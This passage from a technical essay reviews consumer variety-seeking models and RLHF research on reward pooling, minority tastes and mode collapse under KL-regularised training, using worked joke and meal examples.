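| Thursday | 3.4 | −5.6 | −43.9 | Coke |
| Friday | 6.2 | −26.9 | −14.5 | 7-Up |

This person's tastes never change and none of their choices are random, but a table of totals would show a 60% preference for Coke and a lot of apparent noise.

Tracking attributes also handles near-duplicates. An earlier model by Jeuland kept a separate inventory for each brand, so drinking four other colas in a row would not change the appeal of a Coke. In McAlister's model, those colas would build up a large inventory of caffeine and make a Coke less attractive. A model of jokes would need something similar, because someone who has just heard four rewordings of the mugging joke has effectively heard it four times.

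McAlister tested the model on 36 business students, who reported what they drank and ranked ten soft drinks about twice a week for 81 days in 1978. She fitted it to the first 50 days and used it to predict choices in the last 30. It fitted the students' rankings significantly better than two versions of a model that treated every choice as independent, and predicted more of their later choices. This is encouraging for a model with an arbitrary retention factor, but the sample was small, and 72% of the students said they also considered things other than the listed attributes, including taste, price and availability.

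She also worked out that a researcher who ignores inventories will estimate the weights correctly but set each ideal level too low, by exactly the inventory at the time of asking. Someone who has just finished a sweet drink will appear to prefer less sweet drinks than they really do. Asking about preferences in general gives a steadier answer, but it may not fit any actual occasion. For example, someone who alternates between very sweet and unsweetened drinks would seem to want a moderately sweet one, which they never choose.

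### Measuring variety seeking from purchases

Other researchers estimated the taste for variety from the order in which households bought brands, without modelling attributes in such detail. Givon's *Variety Seeking Through Brand Switching* (1984) derived a measure of variety seeking for each consumer and applied it to household purchases of 28 products. *Measuring Variety-Seeking and Reinforcement Behaviors Using Panel Data* (Kahn, Kalwani and Morrison, 1986) organised the field into seven simple models that could be tested against each other. Some of these covered the opposite tendency, reinforcement, in which buying a brand makes a person more likely to buy it again.

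A related model by Lattin and McAlister shows how variety seeking distorts simple counts. Let p be the chance that someone would choose pizza if earlier meals had no influence, and let V measure variety seeking, from 0 for none to 1 for the most. If pizza and curry have nothing in common, the model gives

P(pizza after pizza) = (1 − V)p / (1 − Vp)

P(pizza after curry) = p / (1 − V(1 − p))

With p at 70% and V at 0, the person chooses pizza 70% of the time whatever they ate before. With V at 0.5, they choose it 54% of the time after pizza and 82% after curry, or 64% overall. With V at 1, they always switch, so pizza's share falls to 50%. The underlying preference for pizza is the same in all three cases, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the totals would give score gaps of 0.85, 0.58 and 0, respectively.

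*Market Share Response When Consumers Seek Variety* (Feinberg, Kahn and McAlister, 1992) studies this effect with algebra, simulations and a laboratory experiment. As variety seeking grows, the least preferred brand generally gains market share and the most preferred one tends to lose it. Similarity between brands also affects what people buy. Someone who usually drinks Coke may have a Pepsi for a change, but if a blind tasting convinces them that the two are nearly the same, they may buy less Pepsi because it no longer offers a change.

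Purchase sequences are still far from perfect evidence, because they don't show why people switched. McAlister describes someone who drinks a Dr Pepper because it is on special offer, a Pepsi because the shop is out of Coke, and a club soda to mix with Scotch.

People can also mix habit with a wish for change. In *Modeling Inertia and Variety Seeking Tendencies in Brand Choice Behavior* (1990), Bawa analysed three types of product bought by 1,069 households and found that more than half combined the two. Someone who keeps alternating two days of pizza with two days of curry repeats yesterday's dish half the time. With a model based only on the previous meal, their choices would look random.

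Differences between people can also look like the effects of past choices. In a group of pizza lovers and curry lovers, eating pizza yesterday is a good predictor of eating it today, even if it has no effect on what anyone chooses next. *A Framework for Investigating Habits, “The Hand of the Past,” and Heterogeneity* therefore estimates habit, the effect of past purchases and differences between households separately. The distinction matters in practice because free samples are worth giving out only if trying a brand makes people more likely to buy it.

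McAlister's model is hard to fit to shopping data. It had 12 parameters for each student, and the students' repeated rankings of ten drinks supplied much more information than a short list of purchases would. *Patterns of brand choice when consumers follow a dynamic satiation process* proposes a method for estimating the model from purchases and uses simulations to compare its predictions with those of well-known random models. Even if a simpler model forecast better from a short purchase record, that wouldn't show that the shopper switched brands at random.

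Bass later moved towards a model with memory. *A Model of Stochastic Variety-Seeking* (1994), which he wrote with Trivedi and Rao, includes memoryless choice and variety seeking as special cases, and allows the desire for variety to differ between people and from one purchase to the next.

### Randomness that people choose

Some people are inconsistent on purpose, for reasons other than satiation. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students to choose one lottery from each of several pairs. Each question came up several times, far apart, in one part of the experiment, and three times in a row in another, where the students knew about the repetition in advance. One question offered a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a safer lottery that paid between 32 and 56 tokens.

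When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question. Even with the repeats in a row, 71% did, almost entirely on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. At least once, 29% of the students paid a token to have a computer toss a coin for them. When asked afterwards, most of the students who had changed their answers between repeats in a row said they did so deliberately, and they usually mentioned hedging or diversification.

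Only one of these lottery choices counted for payment, so the students weren't collecting a variety of prizes, and they had nothing to get tired of. Choosing the risky lottery twice and the safe one once gives a two in three chance of playing the risky one, and some people seem to prefer that to committing to one lottery.

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) dispute how much ordinary inconsistency this explains. They point out that the options' average payouts in the original experiment differed by at least 15 tokens in the easy questions and by at most 7.25 in the hard ones. The students may simply have made more errors when the options were close in value, as people do when they compare lines of similar length. Agranov and Ortoleva argued that such errors shouldn't change from one repeat to the next, but they accept that their data can't rule out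 new random noise on each repeat.

In a new experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had 103 students answer 37 questions four times each, including questions of intermediate difficulty. The students' answers became steadily less consistent as the options came closer in value. The students also chose directly how likely they wanted each lottery to be, by picking an urn with a particular mix of four balls. If they had been varying their answers according to a plan, the mixes they picked should have matched the proportions in their repeated choices, but they didn't. In a further experiment, 221 people chose to pay for a coin toss only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never did.

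Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when the option to do so is obvious. Their evidence suggests, however, that most inconsistency in ordinary repeated choices is a sign that two options are close in value, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. A 60 to 40 split therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a wish for variety. But the experiments used lotteries on a screen, and people don't get bored of a lottery the way they get bored of a joke, so the results can't show how much of the apparent noise in people's choices of jokes or meals comes from satiation.

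The mathematics allows either reading. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, analyse people who choose probabilities instead of items. Such a person picks the probabilities p that maximise

u(A)p(A) + u(B)p(B) − c(p(A)) − c(p(B))

where u is the appeal of each option and c is a cost that makes extreme probabilities unattractive. If c(p) is p ln(p), the best probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry formula. Take the mugging joke, which scored 0.41 more than the espresso joke. Setting the espresso joke's appeal to zero, always choosing the mugging joke is worth 0.41 to this person, and choosing it 60% of the time is worth about 0.92.

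The same 60 to 40 split thus fits someone who makes mistakes and someone who wants a mixture equally well. Fudenberg and colleagues interpret the cost either as a liking for randomness or as the effort of avoiding errors. The difference matters to a developer because always giving the top-scoring answer corrects the first person's mistakes but frustrates the second person. Unlike the alternating diner, though, the second person would be content with independent draws, which often produce the same joke twice in a row.

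### Scores that depend on history

Nothing in the Bradley–Terry formula requires a fixed score for each item. A developer can let the score depend on the history h:

P(A preferred to B, given h) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B | h) − s(A | h)))

With the diner's points as scores, this model predicts curry 88% of the time after pizza and pizza more than 99% of the time after curry. Given enough data, it could represent satiation, rotation and most of the other patterns in this section.

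Reward models can already take some of this history as input, because they score an answer together with its prompt, which can include the earlier conversation. A reward model could in principle give the mugging joke a low score when the chatbot has already told it twice. To learn this, it needs comparisons in which one of the answers repeats something from earlier in the conversation.

Some of the relevant history isn't in the prompt. A user may have heard the mugging joke in a different conversation last week, and a rater may be tired of it from other prompts. If that rater picks another joke out of boredom, the reward model will learn either that the mugging joke is slightly worse for everyone or that raters are slightly noisier.

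Recommenders are better placed to represent a taste for variety, since they usually record who chose what and when. But recommendation algorithms seldom model satiation, according to *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021).

A service with correct scores also has to plan ahead. Suppose that repeating a dish lowers its score by 1.5 points instead of 4. The day after pizza, another pizza is worth 8.5 and a curry 8, so a service that sends the best dish each day will always send pizza, which scores 8.5 a day after the first day. Alternating the two would average 9, because pizza is worth its full 10 the day after a curry. Leqi and colleagues prove that choosing the best item at each moment is optimal when all the items are equally good and equally tiring, in which case the service rotates through them, but that this method can fail when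 the items differ.

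## What happens to minority tastes when preferences are pooled?

A single score also causes problems when people have different tastes, even if nobody tires of anything. Developers usually fit one reward model to comparisons pooled from many raters. An answer's score then reflects how often it beats other answers across the whole group, which may be far from what any one person thinks of it.

Suppose a chatbot can tell three jokes: a pun, a mild joke about office life and a dark joke. Sixty percent of its users like the pun best, then the office joke, then the dark joke. The other 40% rank them in the opposite order.

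| Joke | Wins against the pun | Wins against the office joke | Wins against the dark joke | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pun | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Office joke | 40% | – | 60% | 50% |
| Dark joke | 40% | 40% | – | 40% |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results scores the pun at about 0.27, the office joke at 0 and the dark joke at −0.27. A chatbot that always tells the top-scoring joke will tell the pun, which is the last choice of 40% of its users. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same split.

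### Ranking by average win rate

The order of the scores in this example follows from a general result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but that the preference model doesn't receive as input. A rater's identity is the obvious example. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks options by their Borda count:

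Borda count of A = the average, over all the alternatives B, of P(A preferred to B)

The name "Borda count" comes from a voting rule in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them. Fitting a preference model produces scores that correctly predict each option's average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against any given opponent, so the scores rank the options in the same order as their average win rates.

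The proof assumes unlimited data, raters who compare every pair equally often, and a model that can give any option any score, with a small penalty on large scores. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly. For example, developers usually draw the answers for comparison from a language model, so common kinds of answer appear far more often than rare ones. The theorem is therefore a guide to what pooling tends to do, and a real reward model may rank some answers differently.

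Ranking by average win rate can give a different result from majority rule, and raters can exploit the difference. If the 40% who like the dark joke best falsely said they preferred the office joke, the office joke would win 40% of its comparisons with the pun and all of its comparisons with the dark joke. Its average would rise to 70%, ahead of the pun's 60%, so these users would hear their second choice instead of their last. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to misreport like this whenever a developer pools their answers.

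Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose everyone gets 10 points of enjoyment from their favourite joke and none from their least favourite. If the office joke is worth 9 points to everybody, it has the highest average enjoyment, ahead of the pun at 6 and the dark joke at 4. If the office joke is worth only 1 point, the pun has the highest average. Every comparison has the same result in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed procedure that uses only comparisons can always rank options by average enjoyment, even with unlimited data.

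Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training the chatbot with a reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons makes it mention the grants less, which saves most users a slight annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. Asking people to rate how useful each answer is would capture how much more the information matters to poorer students. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

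Pooling does less harm when people's tastes vary in a similar way for every option. If each person's enjoyment of a joke is the group's average for that joke plus an independent random amount, drawn from the same distribution for every joke, then the pooled ranking generally matches the ranking by average enjoyment. Tastes don't vary in this way when some options divide people sharply. In a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1, most options were worth their own number to everyone, but those from 0.8 upwards were worth double their number to half the people and nothing to the rest. These divisive options had the highest average value, but their average win rate was only about 50%, the same as for an option that everyone valued at 0.4. The fitted scores closely followed the win rates.

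Pooling preferences could put novelty at a disadvantage. A strange new joke that half the audience loves and half hates would score below a familiar one that everybody mildly likes, even if the strange joke gives more enjoyment in total.

Hidden context can also change one person's preferences over time. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention raters whose preferences depend on the day of the week. For the diner who alternates between pizza and curry, yesterday's dinner would be hidden context.

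They propose estimating a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which raters judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. With one version of the method, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in estimated value in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed without labels. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that one score is covering several standards, though it wouldn't identify which raters want what.

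### How models score disputed answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected unusually detailed evidence on disagreement for *Artificial Hivemind*. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains real requests with many acceptable answers. For 50 of these requests, they gathered 31,250 judgements from 2,296 people. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers from one to five, and 25 people compared each of 500 pairs of answers. Most preference datasets have only a few judgements per item, too few to tell an even split from a clear majority.

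Jiang and colleagues then checked how closely scores from six reward models and four model judges (language models instructed to grade answers) followed the average human rating. A correlation of 1 would mean a model ranked the answers in the same order as people did, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Answers included | Reward models | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| The 60 most disputed, by entropy | 0.175 | 0.276 |
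| The 30 most disputed, by entropy | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| The 30 most disputed, by share of raters outside the most common rating | 0.378 | 0.188 |

Entropy measures how evenly the ratings are spread over the five possible values. When Jiang and colleagues used it to measure disagreement, the reward models were no use on the most disputed answers. But when they defined disagreement as the share of raters who didn't give the most common rating, the models did slightly better on disputed answers than on the full set. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the findings hold across methods. With only 30 answers, chance alone can move a correlation by more than 0.3.

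In a larger test using all 500 comparison pairs, the best reward model's correlation with human preferences was 0.404, but it fell to 0.169 on the 325 most disputed pairs. When GPT-4o judged overall quality, its correlation fell from 0.239 to 0.032.

Some of this drop probably comes from the test itself. If 25 people spread their ratings evenly from one to five, the average must be three, so the answers with the highest entropy have similar averages and are hard for anyone to rank. Pairs on which people split evenly are hard to rank too. In a related test on answers of similar quality, the results depended heavily on how the answers were selected. The reward models' correlations were between 0.10 and 0.16 when Jiang and colleagues kept the 40% of answers with the closest average ratings across the whole dataset, but stayed between 0.28 and 0.33 when they chose the closest answers within each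 request. The result within requests is more relevant to training, where a reward model scores alternative answers to the same request.

Even if reward scores correlated perfectly with their target, they wouldn't protect minority tastes, because the target is an average over everyone. The study shows that reward models follow even this average rather loosely on open-ended requests. They may therefore give clearly different scores to answers that people like equally, and later training can make a model produce an answer with a slightly higher score almost every time.

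### Protecting the worst-off group

One early remedy was to fit several reward models and prioritize the group that does worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the comparisons come from a mixture of groups with different tastes. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a language model with a reward model.) The method alternates between estimating which comparisons come from which group and fitting a reward model to each group, until the results settle. It then trains the language model to maximize the lowest of the groups' expected rewards.

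Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a language model trained on one pooled reward must serve some groups less well than another model could. The minimum shortfall is larger for groups with more distinctive preferences and for groups that make up less of the population. Other things being equal, it is nine times as large for a group that makes up 10% of raters as for one that makes up 90%.

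An experiment with film reviews illustrates the problem. The majority wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and didn't care whether they were positive. Short, positive reviews would have pleased everyone, but a model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. Average win rates can't fully explain this, because the minority should prefer a short positive review to a long one, and the majority wouldn't mind either way. The way training balanced the two aims probably contributed too.

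For the three jokes, protecting the worst-off group would work well. If the office joke is worth 9 points to everybody, the chatbot should tell that one. If it is worth only 1, the chatbot should tell the pun and the dark joke half the time each, which gives both groups an average of 5.

But Chakraborty and colleagues' method gives a group with 1% of the people as much power as a group with 99%, so a few people who are very hard to please could determine what everyone gets. The method also compares rewards between groups, but Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding ten to all of one group's scores could change which group counts as worst off. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 and a seven-billion-parameter model, both small by current standards.

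### Matching the split among raters

Another approach does not need to know who the groups are. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, fit a small collection of reward models and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer A equals the share of people who prefer A. They measure the error as

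the average, over pairs, of (predicted share − actual share)²

Two reward models together can match the joke example perfectly. One has a weight of 0.6 and ranks the pun first and the dark joke last, while the other has a weight of 0.4 and reverses that order.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of raters. Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is intractable in general unless P equals NP, so they build a collection step by step. They train the first reward model on the vote shares and the next on the remaining error, then adjust the weights and repeat.

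They tested the procedure on four datasets, one of which used model scores instead of human votes. With two to four reward models, the error on new prompts was already lower than any single reward model could achieve if it always picked one answer in each pair. The gains levelled off at around six reward models. The reward models also ranked new answers differently, so they weren't copies of one another.

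The comparison is less impressive than it sounds. A model that always picks the pun predicts that 100% of people prefer it, which gives a squared error of 0.16 when the true share is 60%. A Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% for a single pair with no error. It can't match all three pairs of jokes, though, because it predicts that the pun beats the office joke 57% of the time and the dark joke 63%. Even an accurate prediction doesn't help the minority if the chatbot always gives the top-scoring answer.

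Calibration also gives little protection to small groups. Ignoring a minority of 40% adds 0.16 to the error on a pair, but ignoring one of 5% adds only 0.0025. Halpern and colleagues keep the collection small partly because they worry that extreme personalisation would create echo chambers.

Pairwise data also can't reveal everyone's full ranking. The results for the three jokes would be the same if 40% of people ranked them pun, office, dark; 20% pun, dark, office; 20% office, dark, pun; and 20% dark, office, pun. A fifth of that population likes the office joke best, but nobody in the original population does. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that developers ask raters to rank larger sets of answers.

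A developer with a calibrated collection of reward models still has to decide which answer to give. Halpern and colleagues propose training a separate language model on each reward model. The service could then show several answers together, let users pick the model that suits them, or choose a model at random according to the weights. Showing both the pun and the dark joke gives everyone their favourite. Random choice gives only 52% of people their favourite on any single request (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if the chatbot always tells the pun, but nobody gets their last choice every time. More varied output therefore doesn't automatically serve different tastes, unless people can choose from it or the service knows what each person prefers.

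### Disagreement that isn't taste

All these remedies treat disagreement as information about what people want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that much of it may not be. They separate genuine preferences from three other kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to choose. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, for example when raters are confused or understand "helpful" in different ways.

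In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same routine reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where the same person had rated two very similar items, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. They then examined 44 inconsistent cases with identical prompts and replies, and classed 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences and one case as a genuine preference. Because all 44 cases were inconsistent, these percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

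Inconsistent raters can also bias the average. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the rest. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

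Raters may disagree because their tastes differ or because they are clicking at random. The distinction matters for minority tastes because a collection of reward models fitted to random clicks would reproduce the randomness as if it reflected real tastes. The most useful test is to ask the same people again. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 between a pun and a dark joke. If their tastes are fixed, each will give the same answer a week later. If they are all guessing, with a 60% chance of choosing the pun, each person's two answers will match only 52% of the time, as often as the answers of two different people.

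Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend rewording the question, changing the order of the options and checking whether a person's answers to related questions are consistent. These checks would not detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", so the researchers also suggest interviews and statistical comparisons between groups.

People who want a change make inconsistent choices too, so identifying a taste for variety requires a further test. Researchers could vary what raters read just before they choose.

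| Reason for the 60 to 40 split | Same question a week later | Options in a different order | Just after reading several puns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences in taste | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Guessing | Matches 52% of the time | No systematic change | No systematic change |
| Habit of clicking the first option | Same answer if the order is the same | Answer switches | No systematic change |
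| Wish for variety | Depends on what they read recently | Same answer if recent reading is the same | More people choose the dark joke |

Without this last test, a developer who removes inconsistent raters to clean up the data may remove the people who most want variety.

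## Does optimisation remove variety even when the scores are right?

Suppose a developer has dealt with all these problems, and the reward model correctly predicts that 55% of people prefer a new joke to an old one. Training can still produce a chatbot that tells the new joke almost every time, or one that hardly ever tells it. The result depends on how strongly training penalises departures from the reference model and how often the reference model tells each joke.

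### Training on the score alone

The simplest aim is to maximise the average score of the chatbot's answers:

average score = p(A)s(A) + p(B)s(B) + …

Here p(A) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 55% preference for the new joke corresponds to a score gap of 0.2, so we can score the new joke 0.2 and the old one 0. Telling the new joke 55% of the time gives an average score of 0.11, while telling it every time gives 0.2. The policy with the highest average score therefore always gives the top-scoring answer, however small its lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a split of 51 to 49.

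Answers often tie when an automatic check scores every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a model that always gives the same correct answer then gets the same average score as one that gives many different correct answers.

Training may still favour one of them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that in a simple model of training, the balance between two answers changes at the rate

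change in ln(p(A)/p(B)) = p(A) × (s(A) − average score) − p(B) × (s(B) − average score)

A chatbot might tell a pun 60% of the time, an office joke 30% of the time and a joke with no punchline 10% of the time. If the first two score 1 and the third scores 0, the average score is 0.9 and both good jokes are 0.1 above it. Training pushes the chatbot towards each good joke in proportion to how often it already tells that joke, so the push is 0.06 (0.6 × 0.1) for the pun and only 0.03 (0.3 × 0.1) for the office joke. The chatbot comes to favour the pun even more, although both jokes score the same.

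Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, which is too strong. If every answer scores the same, none is above average and the equation gives no change. When there are bad answers, the drift slows as they disappear. Adding a KL penalty also changes the training objective.

### What the KL penalty changes

With the penalty, training maximises

average score − β × [the sum over all answers y of p(y) ln(p(y)/ref(y))]

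where ref(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y and β is the strength of the penalty. The sum is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise.

A short proof, which Dymetman sets out, finds the best possible model. Define a new set of probabilities

p\*(y) = ref(y) × exp(s(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to one. Rearranging gives s(y) = β ln Z + β ln(p\*(y)/ref(y)). Substituting this for the score turns the objective into

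β ln Z − β × [the sum over all answers y of p(y) ln(p(y)/p\*(y))]

The first term is the same for every model. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between the trained model and p\*, so the objective is highest when the two are identical. DPO has the same optimum if its assumptions hold.

For any two answers, Z cancels out:

p\*(A)/p\*(B) = (ref(A)/ref(B)) × exp((s(A) − s(B))/β)

The table applies this formula to the new joke, which scores 0.2 more than the old one.

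| Penalty strength β | New joke's final share if it starts at 50% | If it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

When the two jokes start equally likely and β is 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split exactly. A β of 0.1 multiplies the score gap by ten and turns 55/45 into 88/12. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, a score gap of only 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. These results depend on the scale of the scores as well as on β, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

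If the two jokes have equal scores, the exponential equals one and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. A joke that starts at 10% ends at 10%, whatever β is. When two answers score equally well, weakening the penalty therefore does not raise the probability of the one that the reference model rarely gives.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. The mathematics is correct, but that probability can be extremely small. With β at 0.01 and equal starting probabilities, the chatbot would tell the old joke about once in 485 million requests.

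A better objection is that optimisation can also add variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, note that whether the optimum is more concentrated than human answers depends on the scores, the reference model and the human answers. They measure concentration by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If the new joke starts at 10%, two answers from the reference model match 82% of the time. After training with β at 0.1, the new joke's share is 45% and two answers match only about 50% of the time. The raters' 55/45 split gives almost exactly the same figure, although the chatbot still tells the less popular joke more often than the other.

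Skobelev and colleagues also separate the part of any gap caused by the objective from the part caused by imperfect training. More data can reduce the part caused by imperfect training but may not change the part caused by the objective.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues focus mainly on the reference model's imbalance. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 99% of the time and a second answer 1% of the time, and 55% of people prefer the second. With β at 1, the trained model still gives the first answer 98.8% of the time. They call the extreme case, in which the model practically ignores one side's preference, "preference collapse". It can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

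To see how common such imbalances are, they generated pairs of answers to the same prompts with two small language models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. The reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's predicted preferences were much more even.

This comparison probably exaggerates the problem. As Xiao and colleagues point out, long answers are much less likely than short ones, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the words and parts of words that a model generates one by one). Twenty extra tokens at 50% each make an answer about a million times less likely. But there are far more possible long answers, and a model can express the same idea in thousands of wordings. So even if one exact text is much less likely than another, users won't necessarily see its idea any less often.

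Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability widely. Training maximises the average score minus the sum of p(y) ln p(y), the same quantity that Fudenberg and colleagues used to describe people who choose a mixture, and the optimum is

p(y) = exp(s(y)) / (the sum of exp(s) over all answers)

For two jokes whose scores differ by 0.2, this bonus gives a 55/45 split regardless of the reference model's initial split. Xiao and colleagues prove that it is the only bonus that reproduces the Bradley–Terry split, apart from added terms that don't affect the optimum.

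The reference model also keeps the text readable, so removing it causes a new problem. The smaller model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is from one token to the next, rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the cause is the enormous number of meaningless answers. For example, if one excellent answer scores 3 and a thousand poor ones score 0, the excellent answer beats each poor one 95% of the time, but matching gives it only 2% of the total probability and spreads the rest across the poor answers.

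They therefore applied the bonus only where the reference model's probability was above a threshold, and kept the KL penalty elsewhere. They measured the gap between each language model's relative probabilities for pairs of answers and the reward model's predicted preferences. The gap was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 under ordinary training, and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16.

Preference matching moved the model closer to the reward model but didn't increase variety by the paper's own measure. In the Llama-2-7B comparison, entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly, was 0.79 with preference matching and 1.05 with the KL penalty. The average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens. This experiment therefore gives no reason to expect users to see more varied answers.

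### Whether the direction of the penalty matters

The KL divergence between two models depends on which one comes first. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's answers and rises when that model gives answers the reference model rarely gives. The forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, so it rises when the trained model drops any of them.

In the standard account, given in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), a model trained to match a target with reverse KL tends to concentrate on a few of the target's most likely regions, while one trained with forward KL covers them all but also produces some poor answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that reverse KL causes the loss of variety in models trained to reason, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have neglected the alternatives.

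GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this account applies to models too simple to match their target. A single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks has to pick one peak or spread itself across both. A language model is flexible enough to reproduce both peaks, whichever direction training uses. They also show that a forward KL penalty leads to a different optimum:

p(y) = β × ref(y) / (Λ − s(y))

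where Λ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Equal scores again leave the reference model's imbalance unchanged, and a weak penalty again favours the top-scoring answer.

The direction of the penalty still makes a large difference to how quickly this happens. For two jokes that start equally likely and have a score gap of 0.2, the forward formula gives a split of 81/19 when β is 0.1, close to the 88/12 from the reverse penalty. When β is 0.01, the forward formula gives 98/2, so users would still hear the old joke about once in 40 requests, compared with once in 485 million under the reverse penalty. The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* lists the type of penalty among the things that determine the target.

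Dymetman doubts that language models are always flexible enough to reach the optimum. His example uses sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and counts a sequence as correct if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. As the penalty weakens, the optimum approaches a model that produces only those nine, in the same proportions as the base model. But the model he trained generated each symbol from only the one before it, so it had no access to the first symbol when it generated the last. With β at 0.1, 97% of its outputs were 0-0-0.

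When Dymetman trained the same kind of model with forward KL, it came much closer to the optimum but was correct only 39% of the time. So a model that can't represent the ideal mixture loses variety under reverse KL and accuracy under forward KL.

### Changing the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty and adjusting the scores to cancel the reference model's imbalance. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, the one that the reference model finds most likely becomes the anchor, z. Every good answer y then gets the score

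new score(y) = s(z) + β × (ln ref(z) − ln ref(y))

If the old joke starts at 90% and the new one at 10%, and β is 0.1, the new joke gets a score 0.22 higher than the old one. This offsets the nine-to-one imbalance, so the optimum gives both jokes equal probability. Answers below the threshold keep their original scores.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model to reply with either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With adjusted scores, many runs gave the two answers almost equally often. Equal rewards should have preserved the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the ordinary runs apparently lost more variety than the objective required. The feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe could explain this loss.

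The results on creative questions were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with one reward model and scored its answers to new questions with another.

| Training | Score from the second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| Ordinary (RLOO algorithm) | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
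| Adjusted scores, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| Adjusted scores, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

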